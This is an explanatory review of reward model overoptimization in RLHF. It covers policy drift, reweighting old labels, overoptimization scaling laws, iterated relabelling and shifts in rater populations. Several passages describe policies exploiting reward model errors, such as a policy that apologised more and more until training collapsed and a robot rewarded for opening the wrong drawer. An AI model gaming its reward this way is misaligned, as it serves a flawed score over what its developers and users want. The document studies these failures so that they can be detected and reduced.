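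A test on old answers doesn't measure the reward model's error on either of these two policies. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Ackermann and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret under distribution shift. The result doesn't establish how often this happens.

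### Why unlimited old data may not help

In the worked example, more old data might solve the problem, since a larger dataset would contain more of the overrated answers for the reward model to learn from. Ackermann and colleagues argued in 2025 that adding old data fails when the reward model cannot represent the true preferences.

Suppose raters like answers of 200 words best, and quality falls along a parabola as answers get shorter or longer. Suppose also that the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word, so its scores form a straight line. If the training answers have 50 to 150 words, longer is always better, so the best-fitting line slopes upwards and the policy learns to write longer answers. Once they reach 250 to 350 words, longer is always worse, and the best-fitting line for that range slopes downwards. Training the reward model on more pairs of short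 answers, however many, would still produce the upward line.

The policy updates are then generally wrong too, because they rely on the reward model's scores. RLHF may therefore settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited labels and training.

The conclusion changes if the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences exactly. A reward model that could represent a parabola would learn the whole curve from short answers alone. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that reweighting the old data matters only when the model is misspecified. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) went further in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proving that for a broad class of well-specified models,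 no method that uses only old labels can beat ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor.

Coverage still determines how much old data is needed. The error in Ge and colleagues' result shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_{\text{new}}\,I_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of old examples and *I* is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a typical example pins down the model's parameters. Suppose the reward model in the worked example has only one thing left to learn, the correct score of the overrated kind. The useful pairs contain one overrated answer and one ordinary answer. They make up 0.2% of the old data but half of the pairs that the current policy would produce, so about 250 old pairs are worth one new pair. More old data would eventually correct the error, but new labels would do it far more cheaply.

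Researchers disagree about which case applies to language models. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models generally cannot represent human preferences. They certainly cannot represent circular preferences. Other preferences are harder to judge, because a reward model that has seen too few examples of an answer makes the same kind of mistake as one that could never have learned it.

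### Reweighting the old labels

If misspecification is the problem, giving more weight to old pairs that resemble the current policy's answers should help. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with off-policy corrected reward modeling. They trained a reward model in the usual way and used it to train the policy on 100,000 sampled answers. They then retrained the reward model on the same labelled pairs, weighted by how much more or less likely the current policy was to write them, and resumed training the policy. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised total training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

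They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. A larger reward model, called the gold reward model, labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final policies in place of people. The table shows how often this model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
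| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Every policy improved, though by only about 3 points on chat. The win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, in a summarisation run in which GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each.

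The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. Standard RLHF did worse with this model than with the smaller Pythia 1B, and the researchers had not tuned its KL penalty. In the 2026 paper by Ackermann and colleagues, standard RLHF with a tuned penalty and a different training algorithm reached 68.5% with the same model.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

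Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the current one and reset the value function, a network that estimates the expected reward and steadies training. They tested these two changes separately, with one run of Pythia 1B for each variant.

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| Value function reset | 60.0% |
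| KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, or about two thirds. The remaining 4.2 points are within ordinary variation between runs. Standard RLHF with the same size of model scored 59.6% in this comparison and 64.4% in another of the paper's comparisons on the same task, a difference of 4.8 points.

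Even those 4.2 points may not come from the weights. To keep a few pairs from dominating the training, the researchers flattened the weights:

$$w = \left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{0.9\,P_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,P_{\text{new}}}\right)^{0.001}$$

P_new and P_old are the probabilities of the pair under the current and the starting policy. The fraction cannot exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that has become a million times less likely still gets a weight of 0.986. The weight can fall further when the policy has moved a long way, for example to about 0.90 if each of the 100 words in a pair of summaries became three times less likely. The correction is therefore nonzero but much smaller than the theory calls for.

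If the weights caused the gain, we might expect a stronger correction to change the win rate. With one retraining and without the 0.9 mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no clear trend. However, stronger weights also make training noisier, which could hide a real benefit.

The researchers never ran the most useful comparison, which would have been to retrain the reward model with equal weights. A second training run on the same pairs would probably produce somewhat different mistakes, and a policy that had learned to exploit the first reward model's mistakes might lose that advantage. Some of the gain could therefore come from the change in mistakes alone.

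Older work also gives reason to doubt that importance weights do much in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image and text classifiers with weights as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded as the networks learned to classify every training example correctly. Once a network makes no training errors, it has no mistakes to trade off against each other. This may not apply fully to reward models, which often see each pair only once, as in Ackermann and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

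Those experiments also tested moving the KL reference alone, without reweighting or retraining the reward model, on the same summarisation task. This raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% and of Qwen 2.5 0.5B from 54.1% to 70.2%. The Pythia result is higher than the 73.6% the full method reached in 2025, but the training algorithm, tuning and number of steps all differed. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, moving the reference did not improve the win rate (82.5% before and 82.0% after), whereas the full method had raised it by 9 points. Retraining or reweighting may have helped with that model, but the 9-point gain comes from a single run.

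The experiments therefore support the full procedure better than they support the explanation behind it. Misspecification may still cause drift errors, but the weights are so close to equal that the experiments barely test this.

### Why distance alone does not explain the harm

The success of the moved reference is puzzling, because in theory it only weakens the KL penalty. If each stage of training reached its optimum, the policy after two stages would be

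$$\pi_3 \;\propto\; \pi_2\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_1\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a single stage with half the penalty. If the harm depended only on how far the policy moves, simply lowering β should have worked as well. Ackermann and colleagues tried this in 2026, and no value of β matched the moved reference. In 2025, no value had matched their full method either.

They argued in 2026 that where the policy ends up matters as well as how far it has moved from its start. If a tiny change to an answer makes its score jump, the score is probably wrong, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. A policy that settles on a narrow peak in the reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error, while a broad plateau is safer. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers fell as the policy settled into flatter regions between updates to the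 reference policy.

The researchers then penalised sharp peaks directly, through the size of the training gradient. With a strong enough penalty, the reward model was more accurate, as measured by its loss, on the trained policy's answers than on the starting policy's. Drift can therefore move a policy towards answers that the reward model judges more accurately. The theory behind the method assumes that true quality changes smoothly from one answer to the next, and the method does not protect against a broad plateau where the reward is wrong throughout.

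*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives another example of drift without obvious damage. It trained a policy on an AI judge's estimates of whether each answer was correct, then compared those estimates with an answer key the judge had not seen. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the judge's calibration error was 7.4%, versus 14.1% for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, the run used less than a tenth of the 300,000 samples in the main summarisation runs by Ackermann and colleagues, so the policy had less opportunity to find the judge's rare errors.

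## How far does quality fall as the policy drifts, and does retraining the reward model stop it?

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its true quality typically rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The fall is smaller when the reward model is larger or has learned from more data. Retraining the reward model on newly labelled answers from the current policy also reduces the fall, but in a simulated test some overoptimization remained after four rounds.

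### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have had to provide a very large number of labels, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The labeller and the kind of prompt stayed the same throughout, so the experiment isolates policy drift well.

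With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient *a* describes how fast quality rises at first, and *b* how strongly overoptimization then reduces it; both values differ between methods. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the formula implies that the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Developers who overshoot the peak somewhat therefore still have a better policy than they started with, but they can't tell from the proxy's score that they have passed it.

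Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies that quality rises infinitely steeply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, so the shape of the curve does not depend on using a gold reward model.

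KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

They also found, surprisingly, that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Another surprising result was that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less from training, but it did not exploit the proxy more.

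### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while *b* was smaller for larger proxies, so a larger proxy helped mainly by reducing overoptimization.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not help. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

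Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they proved that

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because labels can at best identify the best of the answers they cover, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify letting the policy drift only about 2.3 units of KL divergence further.

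The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, *M*, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain from best-of-N closely followed the square root of log *M*. This square root rises by only 40% over that range, and another tenfold increase in *M* would add about 9%. The slow growth is better established than the exact formula, since a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well.

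The experiment also mixes two of the shifts, new prompts and policy drift. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, and tested the proxies on new prompts, so some of the gain may come from better coverage of prompts rather than greater resistance to drift. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

### The limits of a gold model

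Gold models are useful for comparing settings because they can score millions of answers by the same standard, but they are less useful for predicting when people would notice a decline. The gold model in the 2022 experiments gave consistent labels, whereas human raters contradict themselves. This difference may not matter much for the effect of more data. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the gain still grew with more data at about the same slow rate.

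A more serious problem is that the gold model and the proxies may share mistakes. A gold model is itself a reward model, and it too may overrate strange answers. Gao and colleagues built both the gold model and the proxies from GPT-3 models, so the gold model may sometimes have overrated the same answers as a proxy. The experiment would count those answers as improvements. Quality could therefore start to fall earlier, or fall further, than the gold score suggests.

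### Reward models that agree until the policy drifts

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied drift using human preference labels. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

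The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time when each chose the best of 16, both on summaries and in chat.

Disagreement alone does little harm if several of the 16 answers are equally good. But each model also gave its own choices much higher scores than models from other pretraining runs did. Some gap is inevitable, because a model tends to choose answers it overrates. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more with the model that chose the answer, which suggests that they shared some of its mistakes. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

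Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The preference data determines how a reward model should score familiar answers, but its scores for unfamiliar ones depend partly on chance. This makes it more plausible that the policies of Ackermann and colleagues improved partly because retraining changed the reward model's mistakes. However, a retrained model will probably keep many of the old mistakes if it starts from the same pretrained model.

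If reward models make different mistakes, combining several models should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tried ensembles of five, combining the scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between two scores, so separately trained models can score at different levels. To make the models comparable, they added a small training penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

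Ensembles produced better policies than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked best. Ensembles still failed when all five members made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat policies overused formulaic answer formats. A larger ensemble would probably not have helped, because every member would have learned from the same labels.

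### Four rounds of new labels

New labels can correct mistakes that all the reward models share. In iterated RLHF, developers collect labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model (160 million in some runs). Most results combine eight random seeds.

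In the first round, the policy's gold score dropped below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained.

The best method pooled the labels from all rounds. By the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first, so its improvement could have come from the extra data rather than from the labels being new. A second variant used only the labels from the latest round, so it never had more data than in the first. It also avoided the collapse, though it scored lower than the pooled version. Labels on the current policy's answers therefore helped even without more data, and keeping the old labels helped further.

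Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become less varied, so later training had few different answers to learn from. Starting partway between the original model and the latest policy gave steady gains but did not fix the worst runs.

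This seems to conflict with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, who continued from the current policy and saw large improvements. The results probably differ because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, so their next round often began with a badly overoptimized policy. A developer who stops each round earlier may not need to restart.

The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of later rounds. Its first reward model was trained on only 1,000 labelled pairs, while the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than guessing. If a company started with hundreds of thousands of labels, quality would probably fall less in the first round, so the next round would help less.

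### Updates without new labels

Collecting new labels takes time and money, so several methods from 2026 update the reward during reinforcement learning without asking people to judge the new answers. They differ in where the new training signal comes from.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs. An extra loss term spreads the scores further apart.

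*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, which gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. SAVE uses answers that score well above this average as positive examples and those well below it as negative ones. It ignores answers close to the average at first, then gradually includes more of them.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge that follows written criteria. Every five training steps, an AI agent reads recent answers and their scores, looks for failures and proposes changes to the scoring rules. The system tests each proposal on the same answers and adopts it only if it fixes the failure without spoiling scores that were already useful. For instance, if a policy starts inventing statistics, the agent could propose a penalty for unsupported claims, whereas averaging in another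 criterion might leave the score high.

| Method | Source of the new signal | New human labels? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2M | The reward model's own scores, plus the policy's hidden states | No | Win rate of a Llama 3 8B policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 28.4% to 34.5%; a smaller policy's win rate on summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6% |
| SAVE | The reward model's own scores, compared with its predicted average | No | AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 51.7% to 54.2%; average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% |
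| EvoRS | An AI agent's diagnosis of recent answers | No | Quality rose by 2.1 points on writing and 4.8 on roleplay, compared with the policy before training |

The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length. The first two rows compare policies trained with the updated reward against those trained with the original, while the EvoRS figures also include the usual gain from reinforcement learning.

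R2M and SAVE share a weakness, because both train the reward model on labels that come from its own scores. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed. They use the case to illustrate overoptimization and do not test R2M on it. R2M's pairs could make such a mistake worse, since the apologetic answer would get the highest score and become the preferred example. SAVE would similarly count it as positive.

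The policy's hidden states might help, because Huang and colleagues found that they differ between normal answers and answers that exploit the reward model. But the researchers had sorted those answers by hand, and a reward model needs some outside judgment to identify which group is bad. When they updated the reward model on its own scores without the hidden states, as a control, the Llama policy's chat win rate rose from 28.4% to 31.0%, but its win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. Training a reward model only on its own scores can therefore do considerable harm, and R2M's gains depended on adding the hidden states.

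EvoRS adds a second check, since the agent examines the answers as well as their scores. Li and colleagues report that it reduced reward hacking and gave the best results according to three AI judges. But the agent can also rewrite the criteria, so the final reward may measure something other than what the developers intended. Only people, or a judge they have reason to trust, could check whether the new criteria are better.

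### A judge that stayed accurate

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the AI judge's average estimate of the chance that a maths answer was correct stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The policy's score on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key. With random rewards it reached 72.8%.

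The conditions were favourable because the judge was much larger than the policy (about 26 billion parameters against 1.7 billion), each problem had one final answer that was either right or wrong, and the researchers had calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled maths answers from other models. They ran the experiment once, and their company had built the judge. A longer run, a stronger policy or a task without clear answers could well give a different result.

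A second run used only the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. The judge's average estimate of accuracy was now 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The judge had been calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty, where more answers were correct, so its estimates were too high. Training was probably not the cause, because the judge accepted 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout. Harder prompts added more error to this judge's estimates than 100 steps of policy drift did.

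### A failure that grew while success rose

The success rate can rise even as a specific failure becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. A reward model, Robometer, scored each attempt from camera images, and the simulator recorded which drawer the robot had actually opened.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
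|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The figures combine five training runs for each reward. Both rewards were tested with the same task, starting policy and training method, so the reward model caused the extra failures. On a physical robot, training with Robometer also raised wrong-drawer failures, from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts.

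Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy cases in which the robot achieved very little. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts scored much higher than the many that achieved very little, so they became more common along with the successes.

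Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict failures before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube and ignore a similar one. They examined the starting policy's scores for three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in only one of them. The failure rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

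A study that measures only average quality would miss this kind of damage, because the average improved. The maths experiment checked only final answers, so it would also have missed any increase in the use of bad reasoning to reach them.

Luo and colleagues fixed the drawer problem without collecting labels or retraining Robometer. They redrew the camera images to put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method works because the researchers knew which objects should not affect the score. It is much harder to say in advance which features of a chatbot's answer should not count.

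## What happens when the raters change?

Changing the raters can reverse which answer a reward model favours, even if each person's preferences stay the same. In the few experiments that train on some people's labels and test on other people's, accuracy falls by an average of 3 points or less. How developers combine conflicting labels can affect the trained policy more than which demographic group supplied them.

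Raters can change in four ways. A different population may do the labelling. A different kind of judge may take over, such as experts, an AI model, or users whose thumbs-up clicks become labels. The same raters may receive new instructions. Or their judgments may change over time.

### How a new mix of raters can reverse the policy

Suppose group A prefers answer X to answer Y 70% of the time, and group B prefers it 40% of the time. A reward model trained only on group A's labels would learn a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or +0.85, in favour of X. Group B's labels would give −0.41. An even mix prefers X 55% of the time, which gives a gap of +0.20. The gap turns negative once group B makes up more than two thirds of the mix.

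The table shows what the optimal policy does with each mix when β is 0.05 and the reference model gives X and Y equally often.

| Group B's share of the pool | Pool's preference for X | Score gap | Policy gives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 98% |
| 60% | 52% | +0.08 | 83% |
| 67% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 12% |
| 100% | 40% | −0.41 | 0.03% |

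Raising group B's share from half to three quarters moves the policy from nearly always giving X to rarely giving it. Testing the old reward model on the new pool would give little sign of this, because its accuracy on this pair would fall only from 55% to 47.5%. The policy changes much more because optimisation raises the pool's odds of preferring X to the power 1/β, which is 20 here. With a β of 1, the policy would give X 55% of the time, matching the original pool's preference.

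When most raters in both groups prefer the same response in a pair, changing the mix of the two groups cannot change the majority preference. The damage from a new rater population therefore depends on how many pairs the groups disagree on, which average accuracy does not show.

It is also unclear which pool of raters is the right one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the raters' role. If they only extend the designers' own judgment to more cases, it doesn't matter whether they represent the public. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, their backgrounds may matter because of what they know. If they have authority of their own, like a small legislature, they should represent the community. So the same change of raters could be an error or a correction, depending on their role.

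### Training on one group and testing on another

In an early test for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' comparisons and tested them on the fifth's (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the labellers left out with 69.6%. All the labellers came from the same pool, so accuracy could well fall by more than these 2.8 points with raters from a new population.

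*Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner et al., 2024) compared more distinct groups. Raters read two online comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as a religion or a gender, and judged whether a moderator should treat both alike. The researchers trained each classifier on one demographic group's labels and tested it on every group's labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%.

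| Raters who supplied the test labels | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Aged 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Democrats | 57.7% | 58.0% (Republicans) |
| Republicans | 58.9% | 58.8% (Democrats) |

Matching the training raters to the test raters helped by only 0.7 points on average. White raters' labels produced the better classifier for both racial groups, and younger raters' labels did so for both age groups. The amount or consistency of a group's labels may therefore matter more than whether the group matches the test raters.

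The test was lenient, however, because the researchers reset each classifier's cut-off to suit the group it was tested on, which hides any difference in how often the groups object to unequal treatment. The labels also recorded what raters thought the average American would say, not their own views, and the classifiers predicted fairness judgments rather than serving as reward models. Few experiments appear to have different populations judge the same answers and then train a reward model on only one population's judgments. The dataset transfers that Le and colleagues tested change the raters, but they can also change the prompts and answers.

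### From different raters to different policies

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, traced how raters affect trained policies. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers from a shared set of 1,761 on five qualities.

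Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than in average scores.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on each group's ratings. They used DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model, so the experiment shows how raters affect a policy rather than a reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

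| Comparison | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | 0.049 more emotional awareness |
| White instead of Black raters | 0.046 more emotional awareness |
| Female instead of male raters | 0.035 less toxicity |
| Five-point instead of two-point rating scale | 0.044 less toxicity |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 less toxicity |
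| All ratings kept instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 less toxicity |

Ali and colleagues describe the first three differences as 3 to 5 percentage points. The rating scale had only a slightly larger effect than the raters' gender, but the treatment of disagreement had a much larger effect. Part of that effect may come from the amount of data, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers and keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of them. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one label per answer, reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. A majority vote therefore seems to lose information, such as how strongly the minority objected, as well as reducing the number of labels.

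The results do not show that liberal, White or female raters give better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini is also a rater, and its standard may be closer to that of some groups than others. A fuller test would have had each group judge all the tuned models.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions implied by seven public reward models with those of different groups. For each survey question, Elle scored every possible answer with the reward model and converted the scores into percentages:

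$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here *q* is the question and *c* is an answer option. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched people's actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for the worst reward model to 0.930 for the best. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of demographic group did.

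This comparison may exaggerate the differences between reward models. Two models can rank the options identically, but the one with larger score gaps will produce more extreme percentages and may look further from public opinion. Ranking the groups by how well each model matches them is more informative. On US opinion surveys, different reward models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so replacing one public reward model with another may leave the same groups poorly represented.

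### Experts, crowd workers and AI judges

Hired labellers can apply a different standard from the researchers who hired them. In the OpenAI paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their contractor's labellers chose the same text out of four only 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Guessing would give 25%. Ordinary disagreement explains part of this gap, since even people who understood the task similarly often disagreed. The paper warns against testing a policy with the labellers whose judgements trained it, because a good result may show only that the policy has learned their quirks.

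AI judges tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an AI judge pairs of answers on which people had disagreed. It picked a winner in 74% of them, about as often as for pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed over whether a model should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing people with this judge would turn their divided votes into a fairly consistent preference for compliance, which optimisation would then strengthen.

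The clearest test of AI labels comes from Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They took human choices from Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. A reward model trained on 110,000 AI labels predicted held-out preferences worse than one trained on 45,000 human labels. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on the human labels alone. The two sets were different random samples from one collection, so their prompts and answers should be similar on average, and the AI-labelled set was more than twice as large. The change of judge is therefore the most likely cause of the worse predictions.

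The effect of moving from crowd workers to experts is harder to isolate. Driss and colleagues also trained a reward model on 155,000 choices by Arena users and tested it on pairs of maths, science and coding answers labelled by qualified raters or automatic checkers. Its loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by giving each answer a 50% chance of being the better one. But the subject matter changed along with the judges, so prompt shift may account for much of the high loss.

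### The same people with new instructions

Agis Lerner and colleagues asked the same raters two questions about each pair of comments: how a moderator should treat them, and what the average American would say. The two answers differed 10% of the time for raters over 67 and 27% of the time for LGBTQ+ raters. Changing the question even reversed the difference between younger and older raters. They did not train a reward model on answers to one question and test it on answers to the other, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a reward model would lose.

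Changes to a company's labelling instructions may be smaller or larger than this, and outsiders have little way of finding out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that because commercial work is closed, nobody outside can check whether a finished model behaves as the annotators' instructions described.

### The same people at different times

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, a person's ratings differed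 by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

Purely random inconsistency would do limited damage, because it weakens a preference without reversing it, and more labels can make up for that. Suppose the raters in group A pick at random on one question in five. Their preference for X falls from 70% to 66%, and the score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but X still scores higher.

In PluriHarms, people with more consistent ratings also rated the requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. A developer who filters out unreliable raters may therefore also change the safety standard.

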